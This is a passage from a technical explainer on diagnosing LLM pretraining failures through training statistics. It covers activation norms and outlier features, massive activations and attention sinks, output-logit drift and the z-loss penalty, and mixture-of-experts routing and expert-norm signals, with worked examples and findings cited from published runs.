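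Without a matching healthy run to compare against, an engineer can't rely on a low stable rank alone as a sign of trouble, because healthy updates can also occupy few directions. In the baseline run, the updates spread over more directions at first and then levelled off, so a sustained drop in stable rank might be a better sign. But a change in the learning rate or data might also cause such a drop. A smaller run with the same schedule could provide a reference, as it can for the loss, but only if the update spectra of different-sized models follow a common curve.

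## What do activation norms and outlier features record?

Attention sinks usually appear together with a few enormous values in the residual stream, most often at the first token. Logs of activation sizes record the growth of these values, along with much slower changes in the size of ordinary vectors.

### Three measures on one short vector

A layer's activation norm is the length of the residual vector after that layer, usually averaged over tokens. It doesn't show whether the length comes from many dimensions or from one, so engineers also use two ratios:

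max-to-median ratio = max|xᵢ| / median|xᵢ|

norm ratio = √n·‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁

Here n is the number of dimensions, ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean norm (the 2-norm), and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x (the 1-norm). Both ratios equal 1 when all entries have the same magnitude.

| Magnitudes of the eight entries | 2-norm | Max-to-median | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |
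| Eight 2s | 5.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven 1s and one 20 | 20.2 | 20 | 2.11 |

Eight entries of 7.13 would have the same norm as the last vector, but both ratios would be 1.

Averaging over tokens, like averaging across GPUs, can hide a single extreme value, so a job also has to log the maximum.

### Why norms rise with depth and drift during training

Each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector tends to get longer from layer to layer. If the embedding and 80 additions all have length 10 and are at right angles, the final vector has length 10·√81 = 90. If they all point the same way, it has length 810. A norm of 90 in a late layer may therefore be as ordinary as 20 in an early one.

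The norms also drift because the weights do. Normalization fixes the size of each layer's input, so the size of its output depends on its weights. Defazio's argument about weight decay gives a rough level for them. If AdamW's rescaled updates have length u and are perpendicular to the weights, growth and decay balance at

‖W‖ = u·√(γ/2λ)

where γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth lowers this level tenfold. The weights approach it over roughly 1/(γλ) steps, or 33,000 steps for γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, so a slow trend can last for most of a run without any fault.

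Public runs are consistent with this account. In the Pythia models, Conjecture saw the norms of the feed-forward weights rise quickly, peak between the 20th and 40th checkpoints and then fall, which it attributed to weight decay. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model's weight norms stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, and that the product of weight decay and learning rate determined the drift from then on. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) finds that layer norms grew in very similar ways in two OLMo 2 runs with 1 billion parameters.

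### Shrinking norms and ten outliers in OLMo 7B

A falling norm can coincide with growing outliers. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) ran 500 documents through saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B 0724, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill's previous work had found that the norm of T5's parameters kept growing during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, the norms of both parameters and activations shrank, except in the final layer, where the activation norm levelled off.

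Both ratios rose early in training, most of all in the embedding layer. By the end, ten of that layer's dimensions had values well above the range at initialization. Each layer beyond layer 12 had at most one such dimension.

The norm of an activation vector can fall while its outliers grow. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of magnitude 1, then ten grow to 8 while the rest shrink to 0.5. The norm falls from 64 to about 41, but the max-to-median ratio of the magnitudes rises from 1 to 16.

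OLMo 7B's training had been unstable, and Merrill suggested that both the small norms and the outliers might have contributed. Merrill based this conjecture on the checkpoints of one run, without an experiment that changed either quantity.

### How small embeddings produce large gradients

The case against small norms rests on Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*. Normalization divides a vector by its typical entry size σ. A nudge of 0.01 therefore matters little to an entry of 1 but doubles an entry of 0.01. In the backward pass, the same division multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ. For a feed-forward part and the residual connection around it, Takase and colleagues derive the limit

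growth of the gradient ≤ 1 + σ₁σ₂(√d + √d_ff)²/σ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two weight matrices, d is the model's width and d_ff the width inside the feed-forward part.

A common recipe initializes embeddings with a standard deviation of √(2/5d), which is 0.0099 for a width d of 4,096. In a 24-layer model with the usual feed-forward width of 4d, this makes the limit about 54 in the first layer. Multiplying the embeddings by √d, as the original transformer did, raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the limit to 1.8. The limit is lower in later layers because the residual vector has grown by then.

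Takase and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The standard versions had loss and gradient spikes, while versions with scaled or normalized embeddings did not. A third remedy, which shrinks the embedding gradients but leaves the embeddings small, did not prevent the spikes. With 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise at about step 10,000 and training had to stop, but the scaled version trained normally. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both worked about equally well.

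This is good evidence that small embeddings can cause instability, particularly at high learning rates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later test of this idea on the OLMo 2 recipe. Weight decay on the embeddings shrank them and raised the gradient norm. The spike score, which is the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from a rolling average, was 0.16 with decay and 0.092 without it. The final recipe omits this decay, but it also includes several other changes.

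*OLMoE* (2024) found that decaying the embeddings of a mixture-of-experts model improved performance only slightly. The two results are compatible if the decay mainly affects stability and that model was already stable without it. Whether to decay the embeddings matters less for *OPEN-1B*, which normalizes them before the first layer. Its developers found this normalization necessary for stable training with 8-bit activations.

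### Outlier features and massive activations

Dettmers and colleagues (2022) studied outlier features because they interfere with quantization. A simple 8-bit format divides the range from zero to the largest magnitude into 127 steps. If the largest magnitude is 200, each step is 1.57 and every entry with a magnitude below 0.79 rounds to zero.

Earlier work suggested that outliers become systematic only in models above about 7 billion parameters. Later work found extreme outliers in much smaller models, so a small test run can also show them.

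Outlier features are dimensions whose values are large across many tokens, while massive activations are single values that are large at only a few tokens. A common rule of thumb is to call an activation massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations usually occur in the same few dimensions, at the first token or at punctuation and line breaks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward parts produce them. These parts multiply two projections of their input together, and for certain output dimensions both projections respond to the same direction s. The output is then roughly

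λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalized input and λ a large constant. If h has length 64, the squared term is 4,096 when h points along s, but only 41 when their cosine is 0.1. Few vectors line up well enough to set this off.

The first token produces massive activations almost regardless of which token it is. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first.

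The residual connection then carries the large values through the middle layers, until late layers add nearly equal values of opposite sign. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this by showing that when residual connections were removed, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly failed to spread.

Normalization makes vectors with these values nearly the same across inputs. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them 3,000 and the rest 1, dividing by the root mean square of about 66 leaves two entries of about 45 and the rest at about 0.015, so whatever distinguished the original token has almost vanished. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the vector in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same direction and norm across inputs and middle layers. Attention heads can learn to use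 this predictable vector as a sink.

### When they appear during training

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the max-to-median ratio at checkpoints of nine Pythia models. Massive activations were absent at initialization. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

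In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the step and was still rising at the end of the run. A formula with five parameters explained 98.4% of the variance on average. This shows that the curves were smooth more than that they were predictable, since each curve was fitted after the run and a formula this flexible can fit many smooth curves.

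In Pythia models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Conjecture had seen the largest residual values rise, peak and slowly decline. The two findings may be compatible because Conjecture plotted the maximum rather than its ratio to the median. If the maximum falls from 1,000 to 800 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,600. An engineer should therefore log the maximum and median separately.

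### How normalization and Adam create outliers

Conjecture had suspected an interaction between normalization and the Adam optimizer. He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (NeurIPS 2024), tested both. They took the root mean square sⱼ of each of d dimensions over many tokens and computed the kurtosis

K = mean(sⱼ⁴) / mean(sⱼ²)²

which ranges from 1, when all dimensions are equally large, to d, when one dominates. The vector with seven 1s and one 20 has a kurtosis of 7.7 out of a possible 8.

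Outliers appeared with every type and placement of normalization the researchers tried. They then built a block without the usual normalization layers. It scales down each layer's addition to the residual stream and uses QK-Norm to keep attention stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, the new and ordinary blocks both reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the ordinary model but stayed below 10 in the new one, with matching losses, though these runs lasted only 6 billion tokens.

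Adam matters because it rescales each parameter separately, which gives individual dimensions a special status. SOAP, another optimizer, applies the same kind of rescaling after rotating the coordinates. A rotation can turn a single entry of value 20 into eight entries of 7.07 without changing the norm. He et al. compared the optimizers on 125-million-parameter models, then quantized the trained models to 8 bits.

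| Block and optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| New block, AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| New block, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The ordinary model trained with AdamW has a weakness that shows up in its kurtosis but not in its loss, and that otherwise appears only after quantization. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, in some cases without slowing training.

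Outliers are also related to how similar the tokens' vectors are. If the activation matrix X has one row per token, the entries of XXᵀ (products between tokens) and XᵀX (products between dimensions) have the same sum of squares. When tokens' vectors become more alike at a fixed overall size, this sum grows, so outliers must get larger, dimensions must become more strongly correlated, or both. In one 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer where kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had an average correlation between tokens that peaked above 0.8. The same event may therefore trigger alarms on both kurtosis and cosine similarity.

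### Gated attention

The most widely discussed remedy changes attention itself. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate

σ(xW)

where x is the current token's normalized vector, W a learned matrix and σ here a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains the benefit: a head can switch itself off without sending its attention to a useless token.

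In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the gate lowered the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. In a smaller model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate also removed most loss spikes. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model diverged without the gate but trained well with it.

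Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors. In BF16, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart near 1,053 but only 0.5 apart near 94, so rounding can erase a small update to a large activation. This is plausible but unproven, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step that could improve the model by itself.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for gating extends only to models with 15 billion parameters and contexts of 128,000 tokens. According to Kim, Shin and Park (2026) in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, production models such as Qwen3-Next nevertheless use the gate.

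Kim and colleagues also found that models without the gate develop first-token attention and unusually dominant first-token vectors during training, while gated models show much less of either. They build on the explanation that attention sinks cause massive activations. A value vector receives gradient from every position that attends to it. If 4,096 positions give the first token 46.7% of their attention on average, the weights on it sum to about 1,900, compared with about 0.5 for a typical other token. A huge activation would shrink the resulting gradient through the same division that makes gradients large when activations are small.

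### Are they a learned mechanism or a by-product?

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. Their sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
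| Extra normalization of each part's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, normalizing only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activation varies about 400-fold among models with perplexities of 10.0 or 10.1. Attention sinks persist when normalization removes the massive activations, and massive activations persist when the altered loss removes most of the sinks. Neither can be the sole cause of the other, which is evidence that the gradient account is incomplete.

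Yet some finished models depend on these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) set them to zero and found severe damage in models such as LLaMA-2-7B but little or none in others, such as Falcon-2-11B. Earlier work, which Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues review, found that replacing them with their average values can preserve performance, which suggests that a model can come to rely on them as constants.

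Massive activations are therefore best understood as a learned solution to a problem that the architecture creates. Ordinary attention gives a head no direct way to do nothing, and standard normalization makes a huge constant vector a convenient substitute. A gate solves the same problem differently, so a capable model doesn't have to develop massive activations. When they do appear, their onset is a real structural change in the model.

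How an engineer should read the log also depends on the model's design. Activation growth in the first tens of thousands of steps is normal for an ordinary model trained with AdamW, but the same growth in a gated model would deserve investigation. Comparing the log with a smaller reference run, like those used for loss curves, could expose a mistake in the settings that barely affects the loss. For example, turning off weight decay in Sun and colleagues' experiment tripled the largest activation but raised perplexity by only 0.3.

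## What do the statistics of the output logits catch?

A problem in the model's last layer can grow for a long time without changing the loss at all. Each output logit is the dot product of the final hidden vector h and one row eᵢ of the output matrix E:

zᵢ = eᵢ·h

If Z = Σ exp(zⱼ) is the softmax's denominator, the loss when token t is correct is

loss = ln Z − z(t)

Adding a constant c to every logit adds c to both ln Z and z(t), so the loss, which is their difference, doesn't change. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, ln Z is 2.41, and the loss is 0.41 if the first token is correct. With 1,024 added to each logit, ln Z is 1,026.41 and the loss is still 0.41. The loss therefore doesn't show such a drift, and minimizing it doesn't correct the drift.

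### How rounding turns drift into failure

The cancellation requires exact arithmetic. BF16 numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the shifted logits 1,026, 1,025 and 1,024 all round to 1,024. The model then gives each token a probability of 1/3, and the loss jumps to 1.10. Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest logit first, but that can't restore differences that rounding has removed.

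Rounding can also distort smaller logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an older example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. Rounding the first to 128 lowers its token's probability from 0.142 to 0.091.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift is harmful because of rounding. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the output layer's precision. "BF16 mixed" computes in BF16 but stores the weights in 32 bits, while "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights and optimizer averages in BF16. The table shows for how many of the five seeds the validation loss began a lasting rise in the second half of training. Dashes mark settings without a reported result.

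| Peak learning rate | 32-bit | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which stayed healthy, so their size alone did not distinguish runs that would fail. Chen and colleagues distinguished them by rounding error, which they measured by recomputing the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden vectors and taking the root-mean-square difference from the BF16 values. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

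This is good evidence for the mechanism, because changing only the precision changed the outcome. It is weaker evidence of how often large runs fail this way, since the learning rates were far above normal.

### Why the logits move together

As in the rare-word explanation of anisotropy, the gradient of the loss is pᵢ − yᵢ with respect to the logit zᵢ and (pᵢ − yᵢ)h with respect to the row eᵢ. The probabilities pᵢ sum to 1, and so do the yᵢ (1 for the correct token, 0 for the rest), so both gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row, μ, unchanged. The rows of common tokens exactly offset any drift of rare tokens' rows away from h.

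AdamW's rescaling breaks this balance. Suppose the running averages of three gradients are −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the square roots of the running averages of their squares are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. AdamW divides the first set by the second, which gives −0.5, 1 and 1. These sum to 1.5 instead of zero, and over many steps μ can move a long way. The mean logit is μ·h, so if the hidden vectors tend to align with μ, all the logits shift together. Stollenwerk and colleagues found such an alignment in runs that were prone to diverge.

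### Drift and ordinary confidence

A training job can log the mean and maximum logit, the log normalizer ln Z, the entropy of the output probabilities and the norm of E. Some of these take little extra computation, even when a fused program computes the loss without storing the logits. For example, ln Z is the loss plus the correct token's logit, and the mean logit over a whole batch is the dot product of μ and the average hidden vector.

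The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the logits. Rising values do not always indicate drift, because a model that learns to predict well becomes more confident, which requires larger differences between its logits.

| Change | Logits | Mean | Maximum | ln Z | Spread | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Confidence triples the logits | 3, 0, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3.05 | 2.45 | 0.21 |
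| Drift adds 100 | 101, 100, 99 | 100 | 101 | 101.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The maximum and ln Z rise in both cases, so a rise in either could mean confidence or drift. Chen and colleagues divide the absolute value of the mean by the spread. This ratio is 0 in the first two rows and 122 in the third. In their BF16 runs, rounding error as a fraction of the spread increased with this ratio.

A larger spread in the logits can be harmful too. During a brief loss spike in a 162-million-parameter model, the text ended in "Command" and the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model gave "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on this prediction was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 and the spread from 122 to 7, a typical value outside spikes. The model was extremely confident in the wrong token, so low entropy is a good sign only if the loss is also low.

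Logits can also drift downward. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the instability in small models trained at high learning rates, where the logits became very negative towards the end of training. An alarm for a rising maximum would not have gone off, but the mean or ln Z would have shown the drift. Without weight decay, the instability appeared at every model size they tested. Weight decay reduced it in the larger models.

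### The z-loss penalty

The developers of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had seen this instability at large scale. Their remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ(ln Z)²

where λ is usually 0.0001. The derivative of ln Z with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, so the full gradient becomes

pᵢ − yᵢ + 2λ·ln Z·pᵢ

Summed over the vocabulary, this is 2λ·ln Z, not zero. Gradient descent now pushes the logits down when ln Z is positive and up when it is negative. At ln Z = 10, the penalty is only 0.01 nats, but at 1,026 it is 105. (A job should log the penalty separately, or the training loss will appear to rise when only the penalty has.)

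Z-loss pushes each logit in proportion to its token's probability, so it barely affects a single very negative logit. It also doesn't centre the logits around zero. If 50,304 tokens have equal logits, ln Z is zero when each logit is −10.8. A moderately negative mean logit is therefore normal in a run with z-loss.

### How Marin found its growing output matrix

Marin's 8-billion-parameter run began without z-loss because training was stable and the engineers wanted a simple recipe. After the first long cooldown, fine-tuning the model on instructions and answers worked poorly. The engineers suspected the learning rate was still too high at 0.00017, so they lowered it to a tenth of that over about 100 billion more tokens.

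The training loss fell for most of this extra cooldown, then began to creep upward at a learning rate of about 0.000022, according to Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*. When the engineers lowered the rate further, the problem got worse, and the validation loss rose too. The model still did better after fine-tuning, so that test did not reveal the problem.

The engineers first reset the optimizer's state, in case its running averages had gone wrong. They also removed weight decay, in case it was overwhelming gradients that had become small. Neither change stopped the rise. They then returned to the checkpoint from the first cooldown, lowered the learning rate only to 0.00003 and added a little instruction data. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* reports that the loss began rising at about the same point, or slightly earlier.

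A rerun with detailed logging of norms and gradients finally located the fault. The norm of the output matrix was already very large, and its gradient exploded once the learning rate was low enough. A matched run with a z-loss of 0.0001 had neither this problem nor the upward creep in loss. Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* attributes the rise to an interaction between the low learning rate and the matrix's large norm. With the same z-loss, the final cooldown reached a learning rate of 0.000017 while the loss kept falling.

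The engineers could not have traced the problem to the output matrix from the overall loss, because a slow rise looks much the same whether it comes from the data, the optimizer, weight decay or one faulty matrix. The validation loss suggested that an unlucky stretch of training text was not the cause, but it didn't show which layer was at fault either. If all the logits had drifted by the same amount, the loss would not have changed until the drift caused numerical errors.

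Rounding is a plausible link between the large matrix and the rising loss. Marin computed everything but the final softmax in BF16, and a more precise softmax can't recover differences that rounding has already removed from the logits. Confirming this would take a measurement like Chen and colleagues', with the logits recomputed at higher precision. Z-loss prevented the failure in the matched run, but that doesn't establish that it worked by reducing rounding error.

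### A large matrix norm can be harmless

Marin's engineers then tested whether to use z-loss by default. In *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B*, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens, with and without the penalty, under two learning-rate schedules. The penalty had no discernible effect on the loss or evaluation scores but, surprisingly, it considerably increased the norm of the output matrix.

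The output matrix can grow without increasing the logits because the normalization step just before it has its own learned scales. Logits depend on the product of the two, so doubling the matrix and halving the scales leaves the logits unchanged. With z-loss, the scales shrank while the matrix grew. Training recipes usually exempt these scales from weight decay, which leaves z-loss as the only direct pressure on their size.

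An alarm on the matrix norm alone could therefore have flagged the runs that used the safer recipe. In the 8-billion-parameter run, the norm was useful because the engineers could compare it with a matched run and because the gradient was also exploding. Logging the logits directly avoids this ambiguity.

The 1.4-billion-parameter result also doesn't show that z-loss is unimportant elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which removing z-loss from Marin's 2026 recipe, which uses a different optimizer, made results substantially worse.

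### A disabled penalty in Trinity Large

Arcee trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes the maximum and mean logits as a simple early warning of instability. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), the team had planned to use z-loss with λ = 0.0001, but a bug set λ to zero. The maximum logit kept growing, which worried the team enough to add z-loss in the middle of training.

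Values of λ above 0.000001 destabilized the model, so the team used 0.000001, a hundredth of the planned value. The size of the penalty may explain the instability. If ln Z had reached 100, for example, turning on the penalty at λ = 0.0001 would have suddenly added 1 nat to the loss, compared with 0.01 nats at λ = 0.000001. A penalty that is harmless when applied from the first step can destabilize training when it is added after the logits have drifted.

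The weak penalty was enough to stabilize both the maximum and the mean. The training loss never spiked, so the mistake showed up in the logit statistics but not in the loss. Arcee did not continue a copy of the run without z-loss, so we don't know whether it would have failed.

### Centring the matrix or capping the logits

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose removing the drift from the output matrix directly. Their method, μ-centering, subtracts the average row μ from every row after each optimizer step. A softer version, μ-loss, adds λ‖μ‖² to the loss. They compared both with older remedies, including soft-capping, which Google's Gemma 2 models use to replace each logit z with

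c·tanh(z/c)

where c is 30 by default, so no capped logit can exceed 30 in magnitude.

They trained each version at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For models with 221 million parameters, the table shows how much the average final loss exceeded the final loss at the best learning rate. When a final loss was higher than the initial loss, they used the initial loss instead.

| Remedy | Average excess loss |
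|---|---|
| None | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.073 |
| μ-centering | 0.061 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 |

The last three are too close to rank, since divergence is partly random. Tuning λ helped z-loss only a little. The best value tried, 0.1, lowered its figure to 0.101, and λ = 100 caused severe divergence. μ-loss worked about equally well for any λ from 0.0001 to 100.

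Chen and colleagues found that μ-centering, like z-loss, kept rounding error bounded and prevented the late failures in their 28-million-parameter models. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, μ-centering changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so its success is further evidence that rounding error contributes to these failures.

But centring did not prevent every failure. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.3, without the learned normalization scales that most models have. μ-centering and z-loss both failed, with final losses of 7.1 and 6.6. Training the output matrix with stochastic gradient descent and strong momentum, and the other layers with AdamW, gave a loss of 3.17. Stochastic gradient descent preserves the zero sum of the gradients, so it prevents the drift instead of correcting it afterwards.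 However, it can learn more slowly, and with BF16-true precision it reached a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies.

These remedies also change which statistics are worth logging. Centring holds the mean logit at zero, so the mean is no longer useful as a warning sign, although the spread still can be. Soft-capping hides growth in the maximum logit. With c = 30, logits of 100 and 120 become 29.92 and 29.98, so the capped values look stable while the difference between the two tokens has almost disappeared. Jobs that use soft-capping therefore need to log the logits before the cap.

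## Which signals reveal failures inside mixture-of-experts layers?

Step 3.5 Flash has 288 routed experts in each of 42 layers, or 12,096 in total. The router sends each token to only eight of the experts in a layer, so a single expert can fail without visibly affecting the loss.

### Balanced loads can hide collapsed routing

An expert's load is the number of tokens it receives in a batch. Maximum load violation, or MaxVio, compares the busiest expert in a layer with the average:

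MaxVio = (largest load − mean load) / mean load

MaxVio is 0 when all experts receive the same number of tokens and 1 when the busiest receives twice the average. If each token goes to k of n experts, an expert that received every token would raise MaxVio to n/k − 1. For Trinity Large, with 256 experts and k = 4, that is 63.

Some imbalance arises by chance. With 256 experts and k = 8, as in Beam, a sequence of 16,384 tokens gives each expert 512 tokens on average. If the routing were random and independent, the busiest expert would receive about 12% more than that average. Over a batch of 50 million tokens, the excess would be about 0.2%. MaxVio values are therefore comparable only if they cover the same number of tokens.

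A job computes router entropy, the entropy of the router's probabilities, for each token separately and then averages the results. Suppose a layer has four experts, each token goes to two of them, and the router gives four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
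| C | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.970 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.970 |

Every expert receives two tokens, so MaxVio is 0. But the router entropy is only 0.16, compared with a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39, and each token's second expert gets just 2% of the weight. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the same pattern, the loads would be identical, but the entropy would be 1.28 and the second expert would get 43% of the weight. (Averaging the probabilities over tokens before computing the entropy would give 1.39 in both cases and miss the difference.)

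Collapsed routing is also slow to correct because, as in attention, the top probability p becomes less sensitive to its own score as it approaches 1. The derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.4 and 0.03 at p = 0.97.

Another weakness of load as a signal is that training controls it directly. Some jobs add a penalty to the loss when load is uneven. Others add a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts, and raise the bias of underused experts after each step. Balanced load may then show only that the bias is working. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in some layers of the open model Kimi-K3, the bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. It occasionally promotes experts that the router ranked below 400th.

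A job can also log the norms of each expert's weights and outputs. The useful summaries are the ratios of a layer's largest and smallest norms to its median norm, since one faulty expert among 288 could have little effect on the mean.

### Why similar router weights can be harmless

The router stores one weight vector per expert, and some developers monitor the average cosine similarity between these vectors, taking a high value as a sign that the experts are becoming redundant. Huang and colleagues show that this can mislead, because adding the same vector to each of them can raise the similarity without changing the routing probabilities. The addition shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount.

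For example, the router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to each gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. A token with the vector (2, 1) has scores of 2 and 1 before the change and 11 and 10 after it. The router gives the first expert a probability of 0.73 in both cases.

Released models show the same disconnect. Huang and colleagues ran several on 64 prompts and expressed router entropy as a share of its maximum.

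| Model | Router-weight similarity | Router entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 94.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.16 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash preview | 0.18 | 49.3% |

They then varied the training settings of their 8-billion-parameter model. Their theory starts from the margin between two experts' scores for a token. When the gradient favours the expert that is already ahead, a training step widens the margin in proportion to the learning rate. A penalty on uneven load can counteract this if that expert is overloaded.

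Without the penalty, router entropy fell earlier and further at higher learning rates, and stayed lower for the rest of training. With the penalty, the runs showed the same ordering in the first 1,000 steps, but entropy then recovered in several of them. It stayed low at the highest learning rate, 0.05.

Smaller batches also lowered entropy. At a learning rate of 0.01, the run with 384 sequences per batch recovered from its early drop, while the runs with 96 and 24 ended with much lower entropy. The theory predicts this direction, because the variance of the noise in the margin is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. However, Huang and colleagues compared the runs after the same number of steps, so the run with 24 sequences per batch had seen a sixteenth as much text as the one with 384.

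Router entropy also helped locate a fault. By step 15,000 of the harshest FlashAttention run, the attention spectra had clearly changed, but router entropy differed from the healthy run's by less than 0.6%. In two other pairs of runs, removing the balancing penalty changed router entropy by about 16% over training and the attention spectra by less than 2%.

These experiments show that entropy responds to changes in routing, but not that low entropy predicts failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a working model whose router entropy is high in its first few mixture-of-experts layers and very low in its deepest ones. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a stable feature of the design or a side effect of training. The comparison between models also applies a softmax to every router's scores, but some routers, including those of Beam and Trinity Large, apply a sigmoid to each score separately.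 For these models, the entropy is calculated from probabilities that the model doesn't use.

### Exploding experts in Step 3.5 Flash

Routing statistics don't measure what an expert does with its tokens. In the deeper layers of Step 3.5 Flash, the activation norms of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the other experts behaved normally. StepFun compared training without clipping to training with each of two kinds of clipping. The three loss curves were indistinguishable, and expert norms in layer 38 stayed stable. In layer 45, the last one, the largest expert norm exploded without clipping while the median barely moved, so the max-to-median ratio revealed a change that was not visible in the loss.

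Weight clipping, which shrinks an expert's matrix W whenever the largest ‖Wx‖ over its inputs x exceeds a threshold, only delayed the explosion. The norms stayed bounded with activation clipping, which limits each number inside the expert before its final matrix.

The structure of the experts helps explain the difference. Each expert multiplies two projections of its input entry by entry, as do the feed-forward layers that produce massive activations. StepFun found that in the faulty experts, both projections had normal norms but their product did not. If two vectors each have 1,024 entries of 1, both have a norm of 32, and so does their product. If each instead has one entry of 32 in the same position and zeros elsewhere, their norms are still 32, but the product has a norm of 1,024. The product can therefore be very large even when the norm of each projection is limited.

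StepFun traced the largest activations to the first token of very common two-token sequences. An expert that specializes in such a pair can predict the second token on its own. The final normalization divides the residual vector by its size, so if one expert's output is much larger than everything else, it almost entirely determines the prediction. Increasing that output further hardly changes the prediction, so the loss does little to stop the growth.

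To check this account, StepFun fed a faulty expert its own router vector, which should resemble the tokens sent to that expert. Predictions made directly from the expert's output matched the real distribution of next tokens. StepFun also argues that Muon speeds up the growth by making full-sized updates in the same few directions even when the gradients are small, but does not report a comparison with another optimizer.

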